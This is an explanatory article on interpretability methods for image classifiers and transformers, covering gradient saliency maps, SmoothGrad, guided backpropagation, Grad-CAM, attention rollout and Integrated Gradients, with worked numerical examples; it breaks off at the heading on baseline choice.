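# Saliency maps and activation maximisation as explanations of deep networks: how they work, when they mislead, and what generative models add

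## What is being explained, and the terms needed

Saliency maps and activation maximisation are two families of methods that explain what a trained neural network computes. A saliency map is a picture that marks which parts of a given input the network's output is sensitive to. Activation maximisation builds a new input, step by step, that strongly activates a chosen part of the network. Researchers developed both mainly on image classifiers, which take in a picture and return a label.

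The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* uses one such classifier, VGG-16, which was trained on the photograph collection ImageNet to distinguish 1,000 classes. For a picture of a dog beside a book, VGG-16 returns "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. One can ask why this photograph got this label, for example whether it was because of the muzzle, the coat, or perhaps the book. One can also ask what a detector halfway through the network responds to in general.

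An answer about the photograph is a local explanation, and an answer about the detector is a global one. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, where local explanations clarify single predictions and global explanations describe a model's behaviour across the data. An explanation of a detector is global in a narrower sense, because a detector is only part of the model, but it still does not depend on any one input. Saliency maps give local explanations, and activation maximisation gives global ones.

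Saliency maps and activation maximisation both have users outside computer science. In medical imaging, people use heatmaps to check whether a network responds to the disease or to an accidental feature of the data. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, a 2026 paper on chest X-rays, still treats reliance on the wrong cues as a major concern, and describes newer methods that change what the network learns instead of explaining it afterwards. AI models are also entering operational weather forecasting, and Higgs and colleagues review explanations of networks that predict continuous quantities such as temperature. Neuroscientists synthesise images to find out what drives cells in the visual cortex, and researchers who study vision models do the same with artificial neurons.

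### From pixels to logits

We call the trained network being explained the predictor and write it as f. Its input is a list of numbers. For example, VGG-16 takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers, and computes 1,000 numbers, one for each class. These class scores are called logits, and f_c(x) is the logit of class c for the image x. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

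Between the pixels and the logits lie the layers. In the notation of Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a network with three layers is

f(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

Each W is a matrix of weights, each b is a list of constants called biases, and φ is an activation function, which acts on every number separately. Convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, fit the same formula because the sliding amounts to a matrix multiplication. The most common φ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(a) = max(0, a), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function between the layers, the three matrices would combine into one and the whole network would be linear. With ReLUs, f consists of a very large number of linear pieces, and a changing input passes from one piece to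 another when a neuron switches on or off.

A unit is anything inside the network whose activation is a number. It may be a single neuron, a channel (the responses of one convolutional filter at every position in the image, usually averaged into one value), or a direction (a weighted combination of many neurons in the same layer). Researchers use directions when no single neuron corresponds to anything recognisable. One can treat a logit the same way, for example by asking what sort of image makes the greyhound score large.

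### Gradients for the weights and for the input

Training and explanation both rely on derivatives, and the two uses are easy to confuse. In training, the images stay as they are and the weights move. A loss function measures how wrong the predictions are, and the training procedure repeatedly shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, give the rule, which amounts to

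θ ← θ − λ ∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the weights and biases, L for the average loss on the training data and λ for the size of the step.

Explanation begins after training, when the weights are fixed. The relevant derivative is then the input gradient, ∂f_c/∂x, which is the rate at which one output, f_c, changes as each input value changes. It has one entry for every colour value of every pixel, and a single backward pass through the network computes all of them.

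A toy predictor with two pixels shows the difference between the gradient for the inputs and the gradient for the weights. Let f(x₁, x₂) = 3 · ReLU(2x₁ − x₂). For the image (1, 1), 2x₁ − x₂ equals 1 and the output is 3. The input gradient is (6, −3), so brightening the first pixel raises the output and brightening the second lowers it half as fast. The gradient for the two inner weights, 2 and −1, is (3, 3) at the same image, and it describes how the output would change if those weights changed slightly. For the image (0, 1), 2x₁ − x₂ equals −1, so the output and the input gradient are both zero. The output would start to rise once x₁ passed one half, but the input gradient doesn't show this because it describes only the immediate neighbourhood of one image.

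There is also the matter of which output to differentiate. Wang and colleagues allow either the logit or the probability, whereas Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, take the logit. The choice has consequences, since the derivative of the probability p_c works out as

∂p_c/∂x = p_c (∂f_c/∂x − Σ_j p_j ∂f_j/∂x)

and the sum runs over every class. A pixel can therefore raise the probability of "greyhound" merely by lowering the logit of "whippet". The gradient of the logit leaves the competing classes out. Gradient-based saliency methods display the input gradient, or something computed from it, as a picture, while activation maximisation usually takes repeated steps along it to change the image.

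### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it reflects what the predictor computes. Suppose that a network scores chest X-rays for pneumonia, and that for one patient the heatmap, a saliency map laid over the image in colour, covers the lesion, where a radiologist would point. If the network derives its score from a metal marker in the corner of the image, because the hospital that uses this marker treats far more pneumonia, the heatmap is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for keeping plausibility and faithfulness apart in work on language, and the distinction applies to images too.

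The marker in this story is real, though the heatmap is hypothetical. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. Their heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place on the patient and that appears in the corner of the image. In their data, 34.2% of the X-rays from one hospital system showed pneumonia, against 1.2% from another, so the hospital alone is a strong clue to the diagnosis. A heatmap for a network trained to detect pneumonia might not reveal that clue. If it did, a radiologist who saw it centred on a piece of metal might well dismiss it as broken, even though it would be faithful to the network.

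This is why Jacovi and Goldberg reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". They also propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than yes or no. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so anyone who looks hard enough will always find inputs on which it differs from the model. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

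How to measure that degree is still unsettled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validation as an open problem for language models because the decision process is not directly observable, so researchers use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and can disagree. An image classifier's computation is observable in one sense, since anyone with the weights can inspect every multiplication, but there is no agreed summary of those multiplications against which to check a heatmap.

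### The data manifold and its tangent space

Hardly any list of 150,528 numbers is a photograph of something. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) note in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* that drawing pixel values at random would practically never produce a natural image. Yet a natural image can be deformed slightly and still be a natural image. Realistic images thus seem to occupy a thin but smooth region of the space of all possible inputs, like a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. This supposed surface is called the data manifold.

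*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) illustrates the idea with points on a cylinder. Every point has three coordinates, but two numbers, the height and the angle around the axis, are enough to locate it. A flat sheet of card held against the cylinder represents the tangent space at a point where they touch. The sheet contains the directions in which one can move slightly from that point while staying on the surface: up or down, and sideways. Moving in the remaining direction, straight through the card, leaves the surface at once.

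The same survey gives a higher-dimensional example, a set of 64-by-64-pixel pictures of a sculpted face in which only three things vary: two aspects of the camera's position and one of the lighting. Each picture is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, but all of them lie on a three-dimensional surface. The tangent space at any picture has three independent directions, which are the changes in pixel values caused by varying each aspect of the camera's position or the lighting. Brightening a random scatter of pixels is also a small change, but it yields a picture that no camera pointed at the sculpture would have taken. More formally, Bordt and colleagues define the tangent space at x as all directions v such that x + v stays close to the manifold when v is small. The input gradient is a vector in the full 4,096-dimensional space, and its definition does not require it to lie in the tangent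 space.

The manifold is a hypothesis about data, and the term is used more loosely here than in geometry. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) cautions that the low-dimensional description is not formally guaranteed to have the properties mathematicians require of a manifold. The data may also lie on more than one manifold. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) recounts evidence that images of different classes, such as different handwritten digits, lie on surfaces that do not touch and may differ in dimension. If so, a gradual change from a 3 into an 8 has to pass through images that are not realistic digits.

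### Latent codes and generators

Nobody can write down an equation for the surface of realistic photographs, but a generative model can learn an approximation of it. The model trains on many images and then produces new ones that resemble them. Its generator G turns a list of numbers z, called the latent code, into an image G(z). The latent space is the space of all such codes. When the code is shorter than the image, the generated images form a low-dimensional surface, and a small change to z moves the image along it. How well this surface matches the real data manifold depends on the training. Four kinds of generative model matter for the methods in this field.

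A variational autoencoder, or VAE, pairs two networks. The encoder takes an image and returns a distribution over likely codes, usually a Gaussian with a mean and a spread for each entry, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. The code is normally much shorter than the image. To make a new image, one draws a code z from a standard Gaussian and passes it through the decoder. Chen (2026) explains in *How Generative Models Generate* that, strictly speaking, the decoder returns a distribution over images, from which one can draw a sample or take the average.

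In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, the code is again a list of random numbers, usually a short one, and the generator turns it into a complete image in one pass. During training, a second network called the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, and its output is used to improve the generator. The discriminator is not needed to generate images. Duarte and colleagues point out that a GAN has no encoder, so finding the code for an existing photograph requires a search.

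A normalising flow consists of exactly invertible layers. Running them forwards turns a code of Gaussian noise into an image, and running them backwards recovers the code of any image. Exact inversion requires the code to have as many entries as the image. Because even an image of pure static has a code, a search through the latent space produces realistic images only if it is restricted to suitable codes.

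Diffusion models also use a code as large as the image (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023, *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*). Training adds Gaussian noise to real images until nothing of them remains, and a network learns to reverse the process one step at a time. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, which serves as z, and removes noise repeatedly. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this as refining coarse structure into fine detail. In the basic procedure, every step also involves a random draw, so the starting noise alone does not determine the image, though it does in deterministic versions. Latent diffusion models carry out this process on the codes of an autoencoder, whose decoder then produces the pixels.

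## Saliency maps: the gradient as an explanation

The simplest saliency map is a picture of the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, defined it for a classifier that they had trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. For an image x₀ and a class c, they compute the input gradient of the logit f_c(x₀) in one backward pass. Of the three derivatives at each pixel, one per colour, the map keeps the largest in absolute value:

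M_ij = max_k |∂f_c/∂x_ijk|

Here i and j are the row and column of the pixel and k is the colour channel. A pixel with derivatives of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 gets a score of 0.5. This map is often called the vanilla gradient, to tell it apart from its many modifications.

The premise is that a large derivative means an important pixel. Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear classifier, f_c(x) = w·x + b, in which each pixel has a fixed weight and the size of the weight is a natural measure of the pixel's importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to x₀ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function:

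f_c(x) ≈ f_c(x₀) + w·(x − x₀), where w = ∂f_c/∂x at x₀

In a ReLU network, the approximation is exact on the linear piece that contains the photograph, so the map shows the weights of that piece. The pixels with the largest derivatives are those where a small change affects the score most, and Simonyan and colleagues expected them to lie on the object.

They used the maps to locate objects, with some success. They took the pixels above the 95th percentile of the map as samples of the foreground and those below the 30th as samples of the background, then used a colour-segmentation algorithm to label the rest. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, this procedure had an error rate of 46.4% with five guesses per image, although the network was not trained on object locations. The winner, which was, had an error rate of 29.9%. But the segmentation algorithm contributed to the result, and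 a map can be good enough to locate a dog without correctly ranking the pixels that made the network answer "greyhound".

### Sensitivity and contribution

The premise is doubtful even for linear models. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, consider a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is the weight vector, (1.05, 10), so an extra euro raises the prediction far more in the second investment. But if the person has put 100,000 euros into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 euros of the predicted capital and the second for only 10,000.

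The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how the output responds to a small change in an input. Multiplying an input's weight by its value gives its contribution, which is how much of the present output is due to that input, compared with having nothing there. Someone who asks why the network called a photograph a greyhound usually wants to know about contribution, which the vanilla gradient does not measure. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity "local" attribution and contribution "global" attribution, although both concern a single prediction.

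In a nonlinear network the two can come apart completely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on, so at x = 2 the output is 1 and the gradient is zero. Raising x from 0 to 2 produces the whole output, yet a gradient map at x = 2 would leave x black. The same problem, known as saturation, occurs in an image classifier when a feature is so plainly present that slightly more or less of it doesn't change the logit.

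Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a version with two inputs, f = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂). At (1, 1) both derivatives are zero. Deleting either input alone also leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough to keep it there. Only deleting both brings it down to 0. The problem therefore affects deletions of single inputs as well as infinitesimal changes. Sundararajan and colleagues' method, Integrated Gradients, avoids this problem by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input.

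Taking the absolute value hides whether a pixel counts for or against the class, which is why Ancona and colleagues left the vanilla map out of their comparison. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) nevertheless found in *SmoothGrad* that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet. They suggest that the sign there depends on the context. A dark ball on a bright background has negative derivatives and a white ball on a dark background has positive ones, though both are evidence of a ball. The sign is more informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black.

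### Multiplying by the input

The obvious way to get from sensitivity to contribution is to multiply each derivative by the value of its input:

R_i = x_i · ∂f_c/∂x_i

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) interprets the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. According to the Taylor formula, the output would fall by the sum of all the R_i, and each pixel's score is its term in that sum. For the two investments, the scores are 105,000 and 10,000, as they should be.

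For a ReLU network, the logit on the linear piece that contains x is exactly w·x + b, where b collects the effect of all the biases inside the network. The scores therefore add up to f_c(x) − b. In the saturation example at x = 0.5, the function is locally x, so b is zero and the score of 0.5 equals the whole output. At x = 2, the slope is zero and b is 1, so x still gets a score of zero and the whole output comes from the bias. Multiplying by the input therefore doesn't fix saturation, as *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) also notes for this function.

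The opposite error also occurs. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje use the example of a single neuron, max(0, x − 10). Just below x = 10, the score of x is zero. Just above, the output is still almost zero, but the score jumps to slightly more than 10. The bias contributes −10, which offsets almost all of this score, but heatmaps don't show the bias. In a ReLU network without biases, b is zero and the scores add up to the logit exactly. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* shows that such networks are possible, with experiments that include ImageNet classifiers trained without bias terms.

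Smilkov and colleagues describe two further difficulties that arise with images. If black is coded as 0, a black pixel always scores zero, so the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the network recognises it correctly. The products also look sharper than plain gradients, but some of the sharpness comes from the photograph. If the gradient were the same at every pixel, the map would be a copy of the photograph, with all its edges, and would look rather convincing.

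### Averaging over noisy copies

Vanilla gradient maps have bright pixels scattered over the background. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives fluctuate sharply with small changes in the image. Nothing in training forces the derivatives to be smooth, and in a ReLU network they jump whenever a neuron switches on or off. To check, they picked one pixel of one image and gradually added a small random perturbation to the whole image. The image looked the same to a person throughout and the network still classified it correctly, but the derivatives for the pixel's three colour values changed substantially, even relative to the largest derivative in the image.

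Their remedy, SmoothGrad, replaces the gradient at the image by an average over n noisy copies:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + ε), with each ε drawn from N(0, σ²)

M_c is the ordinary gradient map or any other gradient-based map to be smoothed. In the SmoothGrad experiments on an Inception network, a noise level σ of 10% to 20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel value worked best, and using more than about 50 noisy copies brought little visible improvement. Across 200 randomly chosen images, the smoothed maps looked consistently more coherent than vanilla gradients.

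That is a judgement of plausibility, since Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth to compare with. They concede that the speckle might faithfully describe a network that relies on scattered pixels. The average also measures something slightly different from the original gradient, because it includes the network's response to nearby images, some of them visibly grainy. And it does little about saturation. In the example above, if x ranges from 0 to 2 and σ is 20% of that range, or 0.4, a noisy copy of x = 2 has to fall by 2.5 standard deviations to reach the sloping part of the function. This happens about 0.6% of the time, so the smoothed gradient is about 0.006 instead of 0.

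Noise can also push pixel values outside the range of a real image, so the average includes gradients at impossible inputs. *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats this as a second source of noise, which SmoothGrad itself introduces, and puts its share as high as 12.62%. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) groups SmoothGrad with NoiseGrad, which adds noise to the network's weights instead of the image, and with FusionGrad, which adds it to both.

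### Changing the rule at each ReLU

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation alter the backward pass. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) uses a deconvolutional network, or DeconvNet, to show which pattern in an image excited a given unit in a middle layer. DeconvNet starts from that unit's activation, sets all others in the layer to zero and works back to the pixels. Max-pooling layers keep only the largest value in each small region, so DeconvNet records where each maximum was and puts the signal back there. It reverses a convolution by applying the same filters flipped vertically and horizontally, and at each ReLU it sets negative signals to zero.

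Simonyan and colleagues showed that all of this is the same as computing a gradient, except for the last step. Let a be the number that entered a ReLU in the forward pass and R the signal that arrives at it from above in the backward pass. Write 1[...] for a factor that is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The signal that the ReLU passes down is then

- R · 1[a > 0] in ordinary backpropagation,
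- R · 1[R > 0] in deconvolution,
- R · 1[a > 0] · 1[R > 0] in guided backpropagation.

Four neurons are enough to show every case:

| Forward input a | Signal from above R | Backpropagation | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| −4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). Their network had no max-pooling, so there were no recorded positions for DeconvNet to use, and DeconvNet produced no recognisable structure for the higher layers. This is probably because a unit in a high layer responds to many different patterns, so a reconstruction has to be tied to a particular image. The condition a > 0 does this, because which neurons are active depends on the image. The resulting pictures are much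 crisper than gradient maps, but Springenberg and colleagues call the result an "imputed version" of the gradient, not the true gradient.

*Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that a pixel is prominent in such a picture only if some path connects it to the output through active neurons, with a positive derivative at every step. This requirement removes most of the clutter. It also removes evidence against the class, as Wang and colleagues point out for both methods, and even some of the evidence for it. For example, in 1 − max(0, 1 − x), increasing x raises the output by suppressing a neuron that lowers it. At x = 0.5 the function isn't saturated and the true gradient is 1. But the signal that reaches the ReLU from above is −1, so deconvolution and guided backpropagation both discard it and give x a score of zero.

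Crispness also doesn't show that a guided backpropagation picture explains the prediction. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found that the method gave nearly identical pictures for "tiger cat" and "boxer" from a photograph of a cat and a dog. Later researchers found that it also fails tests that randomise the network's weights.

### Grad-CAM: weighting the feature maps

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted a map that changes with the class. Their method, Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), stops the backward pass at a convolutional layer, usually the last. The feature map Aᵏ is the grid of activations of channel k in this layer. Grad-CAM computes the derivative of the logit with respect to every cell of every feature map and averages the derivatives within each channel to get one weight:

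α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂f_c/∂Aᵏ_ij

where Z is the number of cells. It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative values to zero:

L_c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k Aᵏ)

Suppose the layer has two channels on a 2-by-2 grid and the class is "greyhound". Channel 1 responds to muzzles and channel 2 to printed text.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map A¹ | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
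| Feature map A² | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Derivatives for A¹ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Derivatives for A² | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 A¹ − 0.5 A² | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Grad-CAM map | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The derivatives average 0.5 for channel 1 and −0.5 for channel 2. In the top right cell, the weighted sum is 0.5 · 2 − 0.5 · 1 = 0.5. The bottom right cell, where the text is, has a negative sum, which the method sets to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because regions with negative values probably belong to other classes, and they report that localisation is worse without this step. To display the map, one scales it up to the size of the photograph and overlays it.

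The top-left cell is the brightest, even though both derivatives there are zero and a small change to either of its activations would not change the logit. The weight of 0.5 came from derivatives in other cells. HiResCAM, a later variant, multiplies each activation by the derivative in its own cell before adding up the channels. Here that gives 0, 2, 0 and −3, so the top-right cell is the brightest.

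In some networks the averaging does no harm. If the classifier averages each feature map over all positions and then applies a single linear layer with weights w_k, the derivative is w_k/Z in every cell. Grad-CAM then reduces, up to a constant factor, to class activation mapping, an older method that works only for such networks. In other networks the averaging matters most when the evidence covers a small area. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) notes that a small lesion in a scan produces gradients in a narrow region, and the average dilutes them with the background. Grad-CAM in effect assumes one flat spatial pattern for all channels. The paper proves that this never approximates the true derivatives better than the best single pattern fitted to them.

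Grad-CAM maps are coarse because they are computed on the small grid of the last convolutional layer. In VGG-16, this grid has 14 by 14 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so the map contains only 196 numbers, each standing for a square of 16 by 16 pixels. Interpolating between these numbers gives the heatmap its smooth outline. Each cell also draws on a part of the image much wider than its own square. Earlier layers have finer grids, but their channels respond more to edges and textures than to parts of objects, so Selvaraju and colleagues preferred the last layer as a compromise. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues instead combine layers of different resolutions. In their tests, this raised the share of maps whose brightest point fell on the target by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and by 1 point for the largest.

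Guided Grad-CAM recovers the fine detail by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, with a guided backpropagation picture. Selvaraju and colleagues made such pictures from photographs that contained objects of two categories, and asked 43 online workers which category each picture depicted. The workers were right 61.23% of the time, compared with 44.44% for guided backpropagation alone. So the maps carry information about the class, but much less than one might hope. Their fine detail still comes from guided backpropagation and has the defects described above.

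Even a coarse map can expose a wrong cue. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network on search-engine images to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The map gave them a hypothesis they could check by counting the images and retraining the network.

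Often there is no such check. *Saliency Maps* compares three methods on VGG-16, using the photograph of the dog beside the book. The vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad highlight the dog and some areas around the book, whereas Grad-CAM highlights only the area of the book. We cannot tell from the maps alone whether the network used the book or whether averaging the derivatives moved the emphasis there, as it did in the 2-by-2 example.

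### Vision transformers

Many current image classifiers are vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. Each layer updates every token with a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens. The weights used to update each token are positive and add up to one. The weights for all the tokens form an attention matrix, and each layer has several attention heads, each with its own matrix. In the usual design, an extra classification token gathers information from the patches, and the network computes the logits from this token.

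Gradient maps carry over to vision transformers with little change. Grad-CAM can be applied by arranging the patch tokens in their original grid and treating each entry of a token as a channel. A 224 by 224 pixel image with 16 by 16 patches gives 14 by 14 tokens, so the maps are as coarse as for VGG-16. If only the classification token feeds the logits, the patch tokens leaving the last layer don't affect the logits and their gradients are all zero, so the derivatives must be taken at an earlier point in the network.

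The attention weights offer another kind of map, which needs no gradient. The simplest version displays how much attention the classification token pays to each patch in the last layer. But by then each token is already a mixture of many patches. Attention rollout tries to trace the mixture back to the image by multiplying the matrices of all the layers:

R = Â_L · ... · Â₂ · Â₁, where Â_l = ½(A_l + I)

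A_l is the attention matrix of layer l, averaged over its heads, and the identity matrix I represents the part of each token that passes through the layer unmixed. Ignoring I, if the classification token attends to token 3 with weight 0.6, and token 3 attended to token 7 with weight 0.5 in the previous layer, this route adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the score of patch 7.

Attention weights show how much information moves between tokens, but not how that information affects the logit. They are also the same for every class, so they cannot show why the network preferred one class to another. Several newer methods therefore combine attention with gradients. Grad-SAM weights the attention maps by the gradients of the class score, gradient attention rollout does this within the rollout product, and GMAR uses the size of the gradients to weight each head.

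Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared all of these on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or lesion-free. They removed patches from the network's computation, starting with those a map ranked highest, and measured the area under the network's confidence curve. A smaller area means the map had found patches that mattered.

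| Map | Area when the map is specific to a class | Area when the map is not |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.512 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.413 |

For the right-hand column, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the gradient-based maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients so that evidence for one class would not cancel evidence for another. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout then no longer outperformed plain attention, so much of their advantage seems to come from being specific to a class. HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM when both were class-specific, even though it avoids the averaging that misplaced the bright cell in the 2-by-2 example. On convolutional networks, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues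 had found HiResCAM the strongest of the existing methods they tested, but their evaluation gave much of the weight to whether a map highlights the annotated object. The MRI results come from 116 test scans and a single network that was right 57% of the time, so they are a weak basis for choosing a method for other transformers.

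## Attribution: dividing a prediction among the input features

An attribution divides a prediction into one number per input feature. Sundararajan and colleagues define it relative to a baseline x′, a reference input such as a black image. The attribution of f(x) is then a list of numbers (a₁, ..., a_n), in which a_i is the contribution of x_i to the prediction. Many attribution methods also satisfy completeness, which means that the numbers add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input:

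a₁ + ... + a_n = f(x) − f(x′)

A gradient, which measures sensitivity instead of contribution, has no such total to account for.

Higgs and colleagues measured how much gradient maps and attributions differ. They trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz system, a chaotic model with three variables. The system's equations are known, so they could calculate derivatives and contributions directly from them, without the network. The magnitudes of the network's explanations correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the physical reference of the same kind, except for one method that discards negative contributions. With the reference of the other kind, the correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33. A gradient map is therefore a poor substitute for an attribution, even when both are computed correctly.

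### Integrated Gradients

Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't fix saturation, because it uses the gradient only at the input itself. Integrated Gradients uses the gradients all the way from the baseline to the input. Take the straight line between them,

γ(α) = x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1

By the chain rule, the output changes along this line at the rate

df(γ(α))/dα = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i(γ(α))

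Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(x′). The right side becomes a sum with one term per feature, and each term is that feature's attribution:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i(γ(α)) dα

Completeness follows directly from this construction.

The input x now gets full credit for the output of the saturated function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2, where gradient maps leave it black. With a baseline of 0, the path is γ(α) = 2α. The derivative of f is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying by x − x′ = 2 gives an attribution of 1, the whole output. For the two-input version, 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1), the same calculation gives each input 0.5.

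In practice, a sum over m evenly spaced points replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually come within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. If the attributions don't add up to f(x) − f(x′), as completeness requires, m is too small. With only three points on the saturated function, at x = 2/3, 4/3 and 2, the result is 2 · (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.67 instead of 1.

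Sundararajan and colleagues also used the method to find faults in networks. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein, the method gave several atoms identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. This happened because the architecture did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs. In a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they need, the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes-or-no question.

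### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues argue for Integrated Gradients from axioms, because every experimental test they could think of mixed up the errors of the attribution method with those of the network. These are the main ones:

- Sensitivity(a): if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution.
- Dummy, also called Sensitivity(b): a feature on which the function does not depend gets zero.
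- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions.
- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their attributions.
- Completeness, as defined above.
- Symmetry: two features that are interchangeable in the function, and have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, get equal attributions.

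Completeness implies Sensitivity(a), because when only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature must account for the whole change in the output. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) motivates linearity with ensembles, in which several models vote and each model's attributions should count in proportion to its vote. Implementation invariance rules out some well-known rivals, including DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). Both methods pass shares of the output back through the network layer by layer, using finite differences in place of derivatives. The chain rule does not generally hold for finite differences, so the attributions can depend on how the network is built as well as on the function it computes.

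Integrated Gradients is not the only method that can satisfy all six axioms. Integrating along a curved path satisfies all of them except symmetry, and Sundararajan and colleagues prove that among single paths only the straight line satisfies symmetry. But an average over several paths can satisfy all six. One example is the Shapley value, on which SHAP is based. It switches the features from baseline to input one at a time and averages their effects over every possible order. For min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the path. The Shapley value attributes half to each feature, because the output rises only once both features are switched on, and each is switched on last in half of the orders. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these answers is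 "somewhat subjective".

Some of the axioms also guarantee less than their names suggest. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, reports an average correlation of just 0.52 between the attribution maps of networks that differed only in their random seed. This does not violate implementation invariance, because equally accurate networks rarely compute the same function. The dummy axiom guarantees zero attribution only for features that the function ignores. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that Integrated Gradients, SHAP and many other methods give nonzero attributions to suppressors, which are variables with no statistical association with the target. Suppose x₁ is a temperature reading distorted by sensor noise and x₂ is a measurement of that noise. The predictor x₁ − x₂ recovers the temperature, and with a zero baseline x₂ gets an attribution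 of −x₂. This attribution describes the predictor correctly, but it does not mean that a high x₂ indicates a low temperature.

### The choice of baseline

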